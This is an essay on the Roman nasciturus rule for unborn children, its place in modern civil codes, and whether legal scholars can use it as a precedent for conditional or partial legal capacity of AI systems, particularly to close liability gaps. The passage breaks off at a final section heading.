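# The legal rule on unborn children (nasciturus) as a precedent for conditional AI personhood

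## What does the rule about the unborn child say, and how does it work?

The nasciturus rule is a principle of private law, Roman in origin, that treats a child already conceived as born whenever this is to the child's advantage. *Nasciturus* is Latin for "one who is going to be born", and lawyers use the word for a child between conception and birth. The rule typically applies to inheritance. If a man dies while his child is still in the womb, the child inherits as if born before his death. Modern civil codes add the condition that the child is later born alive. Some legal scholars now cite the unborn child as evidence that the law can give limited or provisional rights to something that is not yet a full person, and suggest that AI systems could have a similar status.

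A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold its own rights and duties. Human beings, companies and associations are legal persons. Lawyers call this ability legal capacity and distinguish it from the ability to exercise rights oneself. Domej (2021), in *Personenrecht*, a set of lecture slides for law students in Zurich, gives the example of a toddler who inherits from his grandfather. The toddler owns the inheritance, but someone else has to manage it. Animals and nature have no legal capacity in Swiss law, and neither do "beings from the beyond", according to a Federal Supreme Court decision that Domej cites.

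A legal fiction is a rule that treats something as true for a legal purpose although everyone knows it is not. For instance, Roman law treated a citizen who died in enemy captivity as having died at the moment of capture, so the will he had made while free remained valid.

### The Roman texts and the later maxim

The three most important texts behind the rule are passages in the Digest, the collection of jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian published in 533.

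Digest 1.5.7 comes from a work by the jurist Paul on the shares that the children of condemned persons receive. Paul says that the law looks after a child in the womb *perinde ac si in rebus humanis esset*, just as if it were already among human beings, whenever the child's own advantage is at stake. But before its birth, he says, the child cannot benefit anyone else.

The second-century jurist Julian goes further in Digest 1.5.26, writing that almost the whole of the civil law regards those in the womb as already existing. Inheritances pass to them. If an enemy captures a pregnant woman, the child later born to her has the right to recover a Roman's legal position on return. Julian also lists the case of a pregnant slave whom a thief steals and sells. Her child counts as stolen property too, so even an honest buyer cannot become its owner through long possession. This rule protects the slave's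 owner rather than the child. Roman lawyers used this reasoning for several purposes, and the welfare of the unborn was only one of them.

The third passage, Digest 50.16.231, is also by Paul and comes from his commentary on a senate decree about mothers inheriting from their children. Paul treats an expected child as already surviving only where the child's own right is in question. Others gain nothing from this treatment unless the child is born.

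None of these passages contains the sentence that lawyers quote today, *nasciturus pro iam nato habetur, quotiens de commodis eius agitur* ("the unborn child counts as already born whenever its advantage is concerned"). The nearest Roman wording is in the Institutes, a textbook by the jurist Gaius. He explains that a father may appoint a guardian by will for a child born after his death, since such children count as already born in many other matters. In *Origen y significado del principio conceptus pro iam nato habetur*, Polo Arévalo (2007) surveys a long dispute about the maxim's age. Some historians place it in the classical period, Emilio Albertario thought it was Byzantine, from Justinian's time, and Fritz Schulz called it modern. Polo Arévalo thinks the classical jurists compared the unborn child to a born one to explain particular benefits, and that Justinian's compilers made the comparison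 general by moving the passages from Paul and Julian into the Digest's opening title on the status of persons.

That account fits the texts well, since each answers a narrow question. Erdődy, in *The Regula "nasciturus pro iam nato habetur"*, likewise warns against treating such a formula as a general rule throughout Roman law. One passage even points the other way. In Digest 25.4.1, the jurist Ulpian writes that a child before birth is a part of the woman, or of her insides. He was commenting on the case of Rutilius Severus, a divorced husband who wanted a guard placed over his former wife, who denied that she was pregnant. The emperors replied that three midwives should examine her. Ulpian needed the phrase to explain why the usual decrees on acknowledging children did not apply, just as Paul needed his to answer a question about shares.

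### How the rule works

The child must already be in the womb at the relevant time, which for inheritance is the moment of death. Civil codes have separate, less generous rules for children not yet conceived. In vitro fertilisation has made it less clear when a child counts as conceived. Domej gives students the case of a man who dies in a car accident while his embryos are frozen at a clinic. His partner has one implanted, and a daughter is born eleven months after his death. Whether she inherits depends on whether the law dates conception from the fusion of egg and sperm or only from implantation.

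The advantage must be the child's own, though in practice other people also benefit. Roman magistrates let a pregnant widow draw maintenance from her late husband's estate. According to the historian of Roman law Bellodi Ansaloni, this served the father, who had wanted descendants; the state, which stood to gain a citizen; the child, who had expectations of inheriting; and, indirectly and for the length of the pregnancy, the mother. Paul's limit excludes claims that other people base on the unborn child for their own benefit.

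The rule also requires that the child be born alive. Under German law, the child must have left the mother's body completely and be alive, but need not be capable of surviving (Antomo, 2017, *Die Rechts- und Parteifähigkeit der natürlichen Person*). *Erbrecht Vorlesung 2* (Kesseler, 2015), a notary's lecture on inheritance, discusses a case in which a child dies three days after birth but still inherits, and the inheritance passes to the child's own heir.

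Once the condition is met, the rule takes effect retroactively, from the earlier date. The Roman rules on guardians are an example. According to Ulpian, a man whom a father had named as guardian of an unborn child did not become guardian until the birth. If he had managed the property in the meantime and no child was born, he was liable only as someone who had managed another's affairs without a mandate. If the child was born, he was liable as a guardian for the whole period, including the months before the birth.

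Someone has to protect the child's interest until the birth. In Rome the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, could put the unborn child in provisional possession of the estate, with powers limited to what the pregnancy required. In Germany the future parents act for the child, or a court appoints a curator (section 1810 of the Civil Code, which replaced section 1912 in 2023).

### What the codes provide

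German law contains no general nasciturus rule. Under section 1 of the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB) a human being's legal capacity begins with the completion of birth, and the unborn child has to rely on single provisions:

- Section 1923(2) concerns inheritance. Only a living person can be an heir, but someone already conceived at the time of death, in the translation in *Book 5. Law of Succession*, "is deemed to have been born before the devolution of an inheritance".
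- Section 844(2) concerns the death of a supporter. Whoever is liable for killing a person must compensate those whom the victim was legally bound to support, and this includes a child conceived but not yet born when the injury happened.
- Section 331(2) concerns contracts, such as life insurance, that promise a payment to a third party after a death. If the person who secured the promise dies before that third party is born, the promise can be cancelled or changed only if the contract reserved the power to do so.

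Swiss law takes the opposite approach. Under Article 31(1) of its Civil Code (*Zivilgesetzbuch*, ZGB), personality also begins with life after completed birth, but Article 31(2) gives the child legal capacity before birth, provided it is born alive. This capacity is not limited to listed purposes. Article 544 applies the rule to inheritance. In the English text of Lawbrary's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a child can inherit from conception onwards, "providing he or she is subsequently born alive". The child protection authority sets up a deputyship if the child's interests require one, and a stillborn child is disregarded.

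Domej tests the Swiss rule with two cases. In both, a husband has a fatal heart attack while watching the birth of his first child. If the child dies fifteen minutes later, still during the birth, it never had legal capacity, so the husband's parents can claim a quarter of his estate alongside his widow. If the child survives, the husband's parents receive nothing, even though the child was not yet born when he died.

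French law requires more than a live birth. Under Article 725 of the French Civil Code, an heir must exist when the succession opens or, if already conceived, must be born *viable*, which means alive and physically able to go on living. Article 906 sets the same requirement for gifts and legacies. The child Kesseler describes, who dies after three days, is an heir in Germany without further inquiry, but in France the child's status would depend on medical evidence of viability.

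In Brazil, the dispute is about the wording of the Civil Code. Article 2 of the 2002 code says that civil personality begins at live birth, but that the law protects the rights of the *nascituro* from conception. One school reads the first half literally and holds that the unborn child has only expectations of rights before birth. Another holds that whoever has rights must be a person, so personality begins at conception. A third, intermediate theory makes the unborn child's personality conditional on live birth. A 2008 statute added to the dispute without settling it. It requires the presumed father to pay maintenance to the pregnant woman, and the payments become maintenance for the child upon live birth.

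### One estate, three outcomes

Suppose an unmarried man dies in Germany without a will and leaves 240,000 euros. He has one living child, and a second is on the way. Because he was not married to the mother, the second child is legally his under section 1592 of the Civil Code only if he acknowledged paternity or a court established it. Antomo notes that a man can acknowledge paternity before the birth, so assume that he did. Children inherit in equal shares.

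| What happens | Living child receives | Second child receives |
|---|---|---|
| The second child is born alive | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| The second child is stillborn | €240,000 | nothing |
| The second child is born alive, but the rule does not exist | €240,000 | nothing |

The last line shows the rule's purpose. Without it, the second child would receive half the estate if born a week before the father's death, but nothing if born a week after. The line also shows that the second child's 120,000 euros come entirely out of what the first would otherwise have inherited.

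If the second child is born alive and dies after three days, the baby, unlike a stillborn child, has inherited the 120,000 euros, which now pass to the baby's heirs. Half goes to the mother. The other half would have gone to the father, but since he is dead it goes to his surviving child, who ends up with 180,000 euros in all.

Nobody knows which line of the table applies until the birth, so section 2043 of the Civil Code forbids the heirs to divide the estate as long as their shares depend on the birth. The Romans allowed a provisional division. They assumed that a pregnancy might produce triplets, so a living child could take a quarter at once (60,000 euros here), while the rest stayed in reserve and the shares were corrected after the birth. Gaius applies the same arithmetic in Digest 34.5.7 to a will that names an heir together with an unborn child. The heir takes everything if no child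 is born, half if there is one, a third if there are twins and a quarter if there are triplets. He knew that the estimate could be too low, and mentions Serapias, a woman from Alexandria who was brought before the emperor Hadrian with five children from a single birth.

### What is the child before birth?

Lawyers agree on what the table shows far more than on the reason for it. In *Die zukünftige Person im bürgerlichen Recht und der Beginn ihrer Rechtsfähigkeit*, Gödde traces the difficulty to private law's basic division into persons and things, since the unborn child fits neither category well. Jurists have responded by constructing intermediate categories, which differ mainly in what they imply about the months before birth.

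On the simplest account, the rule is only a fiction. Polo Arévalo reports that the nineteenth-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny took this view. He held that the unborn child is not a person and cannot own or owe anything, but that the law pretends otherwise for a few purposes. On this view, the child in the example has nothing while it is in the womb. Polo Arévalo rejects the label "fiction" because pretending that the child had been born would amount to recognising it as a person already, which the Roman sources never do. That objection seems too strong, since a fiction need only apply for its specific purpose. The German text of section 1923(2), as given in Lexmea's *§ 1923 BGB*, uses *gilt als* ("counts as"), the usual formula for a fiction in German statutes.

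Other accounts give the child a status of its own that depends on the birth, and here the kind of condition matters. Antomo describes live birth in German law as a suspensive condition, meaning one that must be met before a right takes effect. Before the birth, the child has an expectation that others can protect, and it acquires the right itself at birth. This leaves a gap, because an estate passes to the heirs at the moment of death (section 1922), but on this reading nobody can say until the birth who owns the second 120,000 euros. Backdating closes the gap afterwards, but an ordinary condition in German law is not retroactive by itself (section 158), so this account still needs the fiction in section 1923(2) to move the date.

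A resolutive condition ends a right already in effect. If stillbirth is a condition of this kind, the unborn child owns the 120,000 euros from the moment the father dies, and a stillbirth takes the share away as though the child had never had it. This reading leaves no gap in ownership to explain, but it requires an owner who has not been born, which is hard to reconcile with section 1 of the German code. It fits article 31(2) of the Swiss code better, since that article expressly grants capacity before birth. Even there, Domej describes the capacity as taking effect retroactively, which would be unnecessary if it had been in force all along. Roller (2013) weighs the two readings of section 1923(2) against each other in *Die Rechtsfähigkeit des Nasciturus*, a doctoral thesis from Augsburg.

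Partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*) is capacity limited to particular rights or duties, and some scholars apply the term to AI systems. According to Antomo, the prevailing German view infers from the individual provisions, taken together, that the unborn child has this capacity. Partial capacity determines which rights the child can have, but a condition must still determine when, so German lawyers commonly combine the two and speak of partial capacity under a suspensive condition. If the provisions are read only as a handful of fictions, protection stops at the cases in the code. Partial capacity lets lawyers extend it to gifts and mortgages in the child's favour, and gives the child a matching, equally conditional ability to be a party in court.

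Other theories do not require the rights to have a holder. Roller discusses rights that temporarily belong to nobody, and a trusteeship in which the trustee acts without representing any person. By Polo Arévalo's count, most historians of Roman law favour a similar view, that the law reserved the rights and the child acquired them at birth.

One group of German cases can be explained without any of these accounts. The Federal Court of Justice has allowed children to claim damages for injuries suffered in the womb, and in 1952 it allowed a claim by a child born with syphilis after a hospital had infected the mother before conception. No theory of the unborn child's capacity can explain that result, because no unborn child existed when the hospital made its mistake; the claim belongs to the person who was later born ill.

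## How have legal scholars used the unborn child in arguments about AI?

Legal scholars usually bring up the unborn child when they discuss liability for harm caused by AI. Suppose a firm buys a trading program that has no defect and supervises it carefully, but misleading data cause the program to make a trade that harms a customer. Neither the producer nor the firm did anything wrong, so the customer may have to bear the loss. Lawyers call it a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm that existing rules attribute to no one. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, describe drawbacks of the usual remedies. Negligence is hard to prove when nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Strict liability, which requires no fault, may be too harsh on users and discourage producers.

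One proposed solution is to let the AI system itself hold some rights and duties, so that it could, for example, own money to compensate victims. Lawrence Solum discussed legal personhood for artificial intelligences as early as 1992. *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Hawighorst, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Tübingen, cites proposals from 2004 onwards. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering an "electronic person" status for the most advanced robots.

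German law does not yet treat the unborn child as a person but lets it inherit. The unborn child is therefore a useful counterexample to the idea that a legal order recognising only persons and things has no place for a status in between. Scholars have drawn quite different conclusions from the example and rely on it to different degrees.

### Capacity for some purposes only

Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, uses the unborn child to show that legal capacity can be divided. He starts from the jurist Eugen Ehrlich's 1909 argument that legal capacity had developed in stages over centuries and still bore the marks of each stage. Gruber distinguishes the ability to take part in legal relations from the enjoyment of legal protection, and holds that an entity can have more or less of either. His examples are partnerships, associations of flat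 owners and the unborn child. For the unborn child, he cites two provisions of the German Civil Code but not the Latin maxim. Section 1923(2) concerns inheritance, and section 823(1), the general rule on wrongful injury, covers harm to health before birth.

At this stage, Gruber wants to show only that German law already has subjects with legal capacity for some purposes and not others. The inheritance provision is enough to show this. It is a better example than claims for prenatal injury, which lawyers can explain without any legal capacity before birth.

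Gruber needs a separate argument to get from there to software, and he finds it in a case about an eBay account. A man had kept his login details in a desk that his wife could open, and she used his account to offer a necklace in "Cartier style", which led to a claim for infringement. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that he must be treated as if he had acted himself. Gruber reads the judgment as extending the legal subject, so that the law now counts the account as part of the man. That may be acceptable for an account, which does nothing on its own. But a software agent that decides for itself how to negotiate is much less like a part of its user, and Gruber thinks it would become unreasonable to make the user answer for everything the agent does.

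Gruber therefore proposes treating such agents as separate subjects with partial legal capacity. At first, they could only make binding declarations on behalf of a user, much as a human representative does. The law could later let them own property, so that injured parties would have something to claim against, though he mentions compulsory insurance as an alternative. Gruber uses the unborn child to show that partial capacity is possible, not to support this second step. His reasons for giving software partial capacity come from electronic commerce.

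Schirmer, in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, gives a different reason for preferring partial capacity to full personality. He agrees that responsibility gaps exist and that legal personality could close many of them, but he warns of a "humanization trap". In Western law, he argues, personality is above all a moral matter, because human beings must morally count as persons. Making an autonomous system a legal person too would put it on the same level as humans. The law also presumes that persons have rights in general, so lawmakers would have to justify withholding any particular right from a robot, such as worker protection or constitutional rights.

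Partial legal capacity reverses the burden of justification. The system starts with no rights or duties, and whoever wants to add one must show that the system's function requires it. Schirmer describes today's autonomous systems as "sophisticated servants", which act independently but on someone else's behalf. A trading algorithm, for example, trades for the person or company that deploys it. On his approach, it might need the capacity to make contracts on their behalf, but its function does not require worker protection.

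The trap may be less dangerous than Schirmer suggests. A limited company is a full legal person, and nobody has to justify denying it paid holidays. His concern is more plausible for constitutional rights, because Article 19(3) of the German Basic Law extends these to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of each right permits. Hawighorst devotes a section to whether AI systems could rely on this provision.

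Schirmer's example of partial capacity is the preliminary company, which has been founded but not yet registered. German law treats it as a legal subject as far as its formation requires. It can, for instance, make sales and employment contracts, but it cannot do anything that legally requires registration. His article does not mention the unborn child, which would be an awkward example for him. He says that partial capacity is not a matter of morality, and that is hard to maintain about the unborn. The preliminary company is also more like a trading algorithm, because both make contracts, while an unborn child can only receive benefits.

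### Does software need any capacity at all?

The legal sociologist Gunther Teubner is the best-known German defender of partial capacity for software. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, Auer (2019) rejects his proposal as neither necessary nor suited to the risks he describes. She does not use the unborn child in her critique, and the parallel she reports from Teubner is with companies and other juristic persons. But if Auer is right, it makes little difference whether the unborn child shows that partial capacity is possible.

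Teubner, as Auer quotes him, sees an "autonomy risk" because nobody can predict what self-learning algorithms will do. He wants the law to recognise a software agent as partially capable once it makes decisions under uncertainty. The agent could then count as its user's representative when it concludes a contract, and as a person the user employs when it performs one. The second role is meant to close a gap in contractual liability. Teubner argues that a business can currently escape liability by proving that it broke no duty itself and that the error arose entirely within the computer, which leaves the customer with the loss. If the agent had this role, the business would be liable for its errors as it is for an employee's.

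Auer first objects that the need to hold someone responsible does not create a new legal subject. Product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and does not give legal capacity to a manufacturer that lacks it. She also argues that algorithms do not gain legal capacity by communicating and forming social systems. By that reasoning, she says, ecosystems would qualify too, and she would rather give legal capacity to forests and ponds than to algorithms.

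She also argues that the rules on representation would have no purpose if applied to software. Someone who concludes a contract in another's name without authority may be personally liable. This risk deters people, but it cannot deter a program. If its designers can make it take account of a future penalty, they can instead program it not to exceed its authority.

Finally, Auer denies that every uncompensated loss is a defect in the law. Contract law generally makes people liable only for breaches they are responsible for, and most accidental losses remain with those who suffer them. If losses caused by software warrant more compensation than this, courts and scholars can develop stricter duties for the people who program and use it.

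A defender of partial capacity can reply that it is not meant to deter the software. Money held in the system's name would compensate victims, and whoever provided it would have a reason to use the system carefully. This answers the objection about incentives but does not show that partial capacity is necessary, because compulsory insurance could achieve much the same.

Gruber's discussion of the eBay case suggests a better reply. He argues that when judges keep extending duties of care from one case to the next, users cannot know in advance what they will be liable for. A status with fixed limits would make that liability predictable. Auer's own solution depends on such duties of care, and she acknowledges that lawyers have yet to work them out in detail. Even so, a legislature could define the duties by statute without creating a new subject. Auer therefore seems to be right that partial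 capacity is unnecessary, though its defenders can still argue that it would be convenient. Schirmer claims little more than this when he says his proposal may not be the best solution but "buys us time".

Hawighorst's thesis covers the same subject in more detail. She asks separately whether an electronic person is needed for concluding contracts, for contractual liability and for non-contractual liability. The nasciturus appears in her critique of partial legal capacity, which is part of a chapter on *Begriffsverwirrung* (confusion of concepts), and again in her chapter on other disputes about legal status. She writes that recognising an AI system as a legal subject would, for the first time in history, promote a purely mechanical thing from object to subject.

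### Persons in the making

In *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, Mocanu (2022) examines the fuller version of Schirmer's proposal, published in 2020, and discusses the unborn child alongside the preliminary company. She uses the legal philosopher Visa Kurki's "bundle theory", which treats legal personhood as a cluster of separate elements, none of them necessary or sufficient alone. On this theory, partial capacity is personhood with fewer of these elements. Mocanu prefers the term "gradient" because the kind of right matters as well as the number. She refers to the unborn in general and to court judgments about them, but cites neither the maxim nor a code provision.

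In her account, the unborn child and the preliminary company are entities "in the making", and their partial capacity is transitional. She contrasts them with homeowners' associations, which have only the rights and duties that specific rules give them and are not developing into anything else. The software agents that Gruber and Schirmer describe resemble homeowners' associations, since their capacity would follow from their function and neither author expects them to become full persons later.

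Mocanu also describes two ways the law can treat a company that does not exist yet, for example when its founders want to rent an office. Romanian law gives the unfinished company an "anticipatory" capacity, limited to the acts needed for its own formation. Under Article 60 of Belgium's former Companies Code, the founders were personally bound by the lease, and the company took it over once it was formed.

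The Belgian rule is close to the Roman rule on guardians of unborn children. Under both, an existing person bears the risk in the meantime, and the unfinished entity needs no capacity of its own. The Belgian rule is therefore a poor precedent for giving AI capacity early, though it shows how a legal system can manage without doing so.

Mocanu suggests registering AI systems' functions and the capacities they need, to prevent abuse. She notes that a preliminary company, by contrast, keeps its special status only while it is unregistered. She does not claim that AI systems are themselves developing into persons.

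The final pages of Gruber's paper come closest to describing an AI system awaiting birth. There he turns from commercial capacity to dignity and basic rights, which he says a machine could receive only if human society came to accept it as a member. He calls this process a "moral and legal birth". He argues that even the "completion of birth" in section 1 of the German Civil Code is partly a decision about who belongs to human society and from when. To be accepted, a machine would need a body and some striving for recognition, and people would have to be able to empathise with it. Gruber thinks a humanoid robot might meet these conditions in the distant future. But he does not suggest that this prospect should protect the robot beforehand, as the nasciturus rule protects an unborn child. The partial capacity he proposes for today's software does not depend on any such later event either.

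Partial legal capacity has also done serious harm. Mocanu briefly notes that after jurists defined the concept in the 1930s, it was distorted and used to disenfranchise Jews. This history bears on Schirmer's argument. He values partial capacity because every right has to be justified before it is added. That is a reasonable safeguard for a trading algorithm, but applied to human beings, the same method takes away the general status that protects them and leaves only the rights that those in power choose to grant. Pizzetti (2021), in *Embryos, Organoids and Robots*, cites a constitutional barrier against this, Article 22 of the Italian Constitution of 1948, which forbids depriving anyone of legal capacity for political reasons.

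### Subjects without personhood

Italian scholars approach the comparison by distinguishing a person from a legal subject. Novelli and colleagues define a legal subject as anything to which at least one rule gives a right or a duty, or the possibility of acquiring one. They define a person as something with a general ability to acquire economic rights and obligations, as humans and companies have.

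Legal scholars use the unborn child in two ways. The first is as a test case for personhood. They argue that lawmakers must weigh the consequences before making anything a person, so an entity's properties, such as intelligence or sentience, cannot settle the matter alone. Full personhood for the unborn, for example, would affect abortion, inheritance and medical liability.

Novelli and colleagues also use the unborn child in a more ambitious argument, that the law could treat autonomous AI systems as legal subjects while legislators remain undecided about personhood. The Italian Civil Code does not make the unborn child a person, and Italian law permits abortion. Yet the courts have awarded damages for prenatal injury, reasoning from the Constitution and international law that the unborn child is a legal subject whose interests count to some extent. Novelli and colleagues think the law could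 similarly recognise the contracts that an AI system concludes, for example, or cap its user's liability. If users eventually risked only the resources they had committed to the system, the change from subject to person would be almost complete.

Novelli and colleagues take a method from the Italian cases, where the law deals with particular interests first and leaves the question of personhood open. They do not argue that software resembles a fetus, and they say that AI systems differ so much from existing legal persons that analogies are highly questionable. They want legislatures rather than courts to make any grant of general personality.

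The label "legal subject" may not add much. *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (Pizzetti, 2025) mentions a 2015 decision of Italy's Court of Cassation in a wrongful-life case, in which a child claims damages for having been born. The court said it was not strictly necessary to recognise the unborn child as a legal subject in order to protect its interest. If so, the law could presumably also regulate an AI system's contracts without calling the system a legal subject, as Auer would expect.

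Pizzetti's two articles come closest to the nasciturus rule. In 2021 he describes the Roman rule on inheritance and notes that Article 1 of the Italian Civil Code still contains it. In 2025 he also quotes Digest 1.5.7 in a footnote. But he presents the rule mainly as a starting point from which Italian law has moved on. Act 40/2004, on assisted reproduction, names the conceived among the subjects whose rights it protects. As Pizzetti reads it, this protection covers personal interests such as health and development, and applies even if no birth follows. The status he compares with that of AI is therefore not conditional on birth.

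In the 2021 article, Pizzetti considers whether three kinds of entity should be legal subjects. He argues that embryos qualify because they are human and can develop into a born human being. Cerebral organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells, do not qualify because they can never develop into one. AI systems cannot either, but he says they "maybe" qualify because they are artificial beings capable of acting autonomously. Legal status gives an embryo a basis for rights such as life and health, while for an AI system it would be a way to impose responsibility for damage. He reserves dignity for human beings, born and unborn, partly so that the law can restrict machines as firmly as human safety requires.

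None of the arguments described here, by Gruber, Schirmer, Mocanu, Pizzetti, and Novelli and colleagues, bases a legal status for AI on the maxim. Gruber relies on provisions of the German code and Schirmer on companies. Mocanu, like Novelli and colleagues, relies on the legal treatment of the unborn more generally. Pizzetti, the only one of them to quote the Roman text, had by 2025 moved further from a shared status for embryos and machines. He now proposes "legal agentivity", a separate category for advanced robots between personhood and the status of a thing, which would reflect their ability to act in legal transactions.

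## Does the comparison between an unborn child and an AI system hold?

How closely software resembles an unborn child matters for a proposal to protect an AI system now because it may become a person later. Anyone who proposes this has to name an event equivalent to birth, say which system the protection belongs to, and say what could count as that system's advantage. Gruber's use of the unborn child was less ambitious and did not depend on the resemblance.

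### What would take the place of birth?

Birth is easy to observe, and a pregnancy ends within months, whether or not the child is born alive, so heirs waiting to divide an estate know roughly how long they will have to wait. An AI system has no comparable event. Its developers finish training it and release it, but neither step shows whether it should be a legal person.

A legislature could choose an event instead, such as entry in a public register. Rębisz (2024), in *Podmiotowość prawna sztucznej inteligencji*, a doctoral thesis from Rzeszów in Poland, describes how an advanced AI system would gain legal capacity when it is registered. The people who want to use the system would apply to register it, with the consent of all its co-owners and a charter setting out how it may operate. It would lose capacity when it is removed from the register, after a liquidation to settle its affairs,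 much as a company does.

Rębisz quotes the Latin maxim only when discussing human beings, where he argues that the unborn child has no legal capacity in current Polish law. For AI, he sets birth aside as a medical concept that fits only natural persons, and takes companies as his model instead. A Polish limited company gains legal capacity when its articles are signed, before it is registered, but his AI system would be a mere object until it was registered, so his scheme has no stage equivalent to pregnancy.

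Registration would provide a date that anyone could check, but unlike birth, it would depend on the owners, who could apply early, late or never. Rębisz points out that a birth certificate only records a birth, whereas the entry he proposes would create the new legal subject. A defender can reply that inheritance already depends on registration in some cases. Under Article 927 of the Polish Civil Code, a foundation created by will can inherit if it is entered in the register within two years of the will's announcement. This is a conditional status with a deadline, and it works well without a birth. But an advocate who can rely on the rule about foundations doesn't need the comparison with an unborn child.

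A capability test would leave less for the owners to decide, and it might even be the right test for commerce. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that an AI system can make contracts if its business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour to what it has signed, whether or not it has any inner experience of understanding the contract. However, developers could train a system to pass or fail such a test, and the legislature would have to justify the pass mark.

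Dutch courts have struggled to justify a similar threshold for the unborn. *Unborn and Future Children as New Legal Subjects* (ten Haaf, 2017) examines family supervision orders, which appoint a guardian to oversee a child's development. Dutch judges have used the nasciturus rule to impose these orders before birth, for example where the mother's drug use endangers the child. They do so only from the 24th week of pregnancy, when the fetus is viable and abortion is no longer legal. One judge refused an order at 17 weeks because it would in effect place the mother under supervision. Ten Haaf objects that this is equally true at 24 weeks. She argues that the likelihood of birth better explains the threshold, since a woman who has not ended the pregnancy by then presumably intends to have the child. A high score on a capability test does not similarly show that the law is likely to recognise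 an AI system one day.

The third candidate is a finding that the system is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences such as pain. Sentience comes closest to what matters about a child, but there is no agreed way to establish it. If experts established in 2035 that a model had been sentient since 2030, no legal fiction would be needed to treat it as a sentient being during those five years. The better parallel would be a court ruling that establishes paternity after a man's death, which also recognises a fact that was true before the ruling.

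How much certainty the law needs depends on what it is protecting. Ten Haaf points out that claims to property can wait until the birth, but the child's health needs protection before then. The law therefore has to restrict the mother's freedom for the sake of a child who, if stillborn, counts under the Dutch code as never having existed. In her words, a "promise of existence" then replaces existence as the basis for legal personality.

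An AI system's claim to money could wait in the same way, but a ban on deleting the system would burden the developer at once. That burden would rest on a much weaker prospect of personhood than a pregnancy at 24 weeks offers. The developer could also avoid the ban by deleting the system before it applied. Ten Haaf sees a similar problem with supervision early in pregnancy, because a woman could lawfully end the pregnancy to escape it.

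### Which model is the child?

Roman lawyers reserved shares in case triplets were born, so the law can cope with an unknown number of claimants. But relatives cannot increase the number of unborn children after the father's death to enlarge their side's share of the estate. The operator of an AI model, by contrast, can copy it at any time, alter the copies, or retire the original and give its name to a successor. It is also unclear whether the law should count the stored weights (the numbers that training produces), each running instance of the model, or something else.

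In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that the law should recognise some future AI systems as persons, but only if they are "suitably individuated". They acknowledge that the literature has not settled which systems or instances would qualify.

One way around the problem is to attach the rights to an entry in a register and let different models act under it. Kurki uses the term "legal platform" for a set of rights and duties held under one name. He imagines a foundation for preserving an old manuscript, with a single AI system doing all the work. Every five years the foundation replaces the system with a better one. The old system can then no longer hold any claims, because it held them only as the foundation's administrator.

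This makes copying harmless, because it no longer matters which model is which, but it also gives up the comparison with the unborn. Kurki notes that a child's platform stays with her from birth to death, and that her guardian cannot merge it into his own. Nor may anyone take an inheritance meant for a particular child and give it to one born later.

### What could be to its advantage?

The nasciturus rule applies only where the child stands to gain, so it requires a being for whom things can go well or badly. The philosophers whom ten Haaf discusses link this capacity to some form of mental life. Joel Feinberg, for example, held that interests arise from desires and hopes, which require awareness. A car has no interests of its own, even if people take an interest in it.

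An early embryo has no desires or hopes either, yet it can inherit because the law protects the interests it will have after birth. A defender of the comparison can therefore argue that a model need not be sentient now if it will be later. This is a good reply, but it requires a reason to expect later sentience. Ten Haaf reports a distinction between actual future people, who will exist in the normal course of events, and merely potential people, who never will. Only the first group will ever have interests for the law to protect. An unborn child at 24 weeks very probably belongs to that group, but nobody can say the same of a particular AI model.

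Kurki's theory of legal personhood leads to a similar limit on the comparison. An infant is a purely passive legal person, which holds rights but cannot exercise them itself or be held responsible for what it does. Kurki argues that an AI system could have this status only if it were of "ultimate value", meaning that it mattered for its own sake. Any other AI system could be a legal person only through what it does, such as bearing duties or making contracts. An unborn child does neither, so it is a precedent only for AI systems that matter for their own sake, or will do so, and not for the trading programs and software agents that most of the liability debate is about.

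Theories of rights support the same conclusion. Kurki (2023) explains the two main ones in *Legal Personhood*. Under the interest theory, someone has a right if another person's duty serves their interests. Under the will theory, the right belongs to whoever can choose to enforce or waive the duty. An unborn child has a future interest in its inheritance but cannot waive anything. A capable software agent might well decide whether to waive a debt, yet have no interest of its own in being paid. Anyone who argues from the unborn child therefore has to adopt the interest theory, and ordinary commercial software has a weaker case under that theory than under the will theory.

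Even an AI system with interests would not have to be a legal person. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids cruelty to household robots because people believe the robots feel pain. If the robots do matter for their own sake, the Act gives them rights, but they remain property, as animals do.

Ten Haaf describes an even lighter status, in which the law protects an interest without turning it into a right. Her example is a 2005 judgment of the Dutch Supreme Court about a girl called Kelly, who was born with a severe genetic condition after an obstetrician thought a prenatal test unnecessary. The court awarded her damages. On ten Haaf's reading, it held that Kelly had an interest in not being born, but no right to it. Such interests are easier to outweigh than rights, and ten Haaf calls them a "lite" version of rights. A legislature unsure about AI sentience could similarly require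 developers to consider a model's possible interests, without predicting whether the model will ever be a person.

### Who is supposed to benefit?

Most of the liability proposals aim to benefit injured people rather than the AI system. That is almost the opposite of the Roman rule, which Paul confined to the child's own advantage. Rębisz says that legal status for AI must serve human beings and should not be a reward for sophistication. He would let victims claim directly from the system, with compulsory insurance and secondary liability for its users.

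The rule on unborn children exists for the child's sake, while the purpose of the liability proposals is payment to others. A defender of the comparison might rightly answer that advantages and burdens are hard to separate. An heir takes over debts along with property, and an AI system with its own money could keep what it earns as well as pay for what it damages. But the heir's debts are a side effect of a rule meant to benefit the child.

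Kurki's comparison with slavery fits that purpose better, though slavery is a far less attractive precedent than the unborn child. In the American South before the Civil War, slaves could face criminal punishment although the law treated them as property. He thinks this protected slave owners and third parties, and that criminal responsibility for AI systems could protect people in much the same way.

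### Which class of persons would it join?

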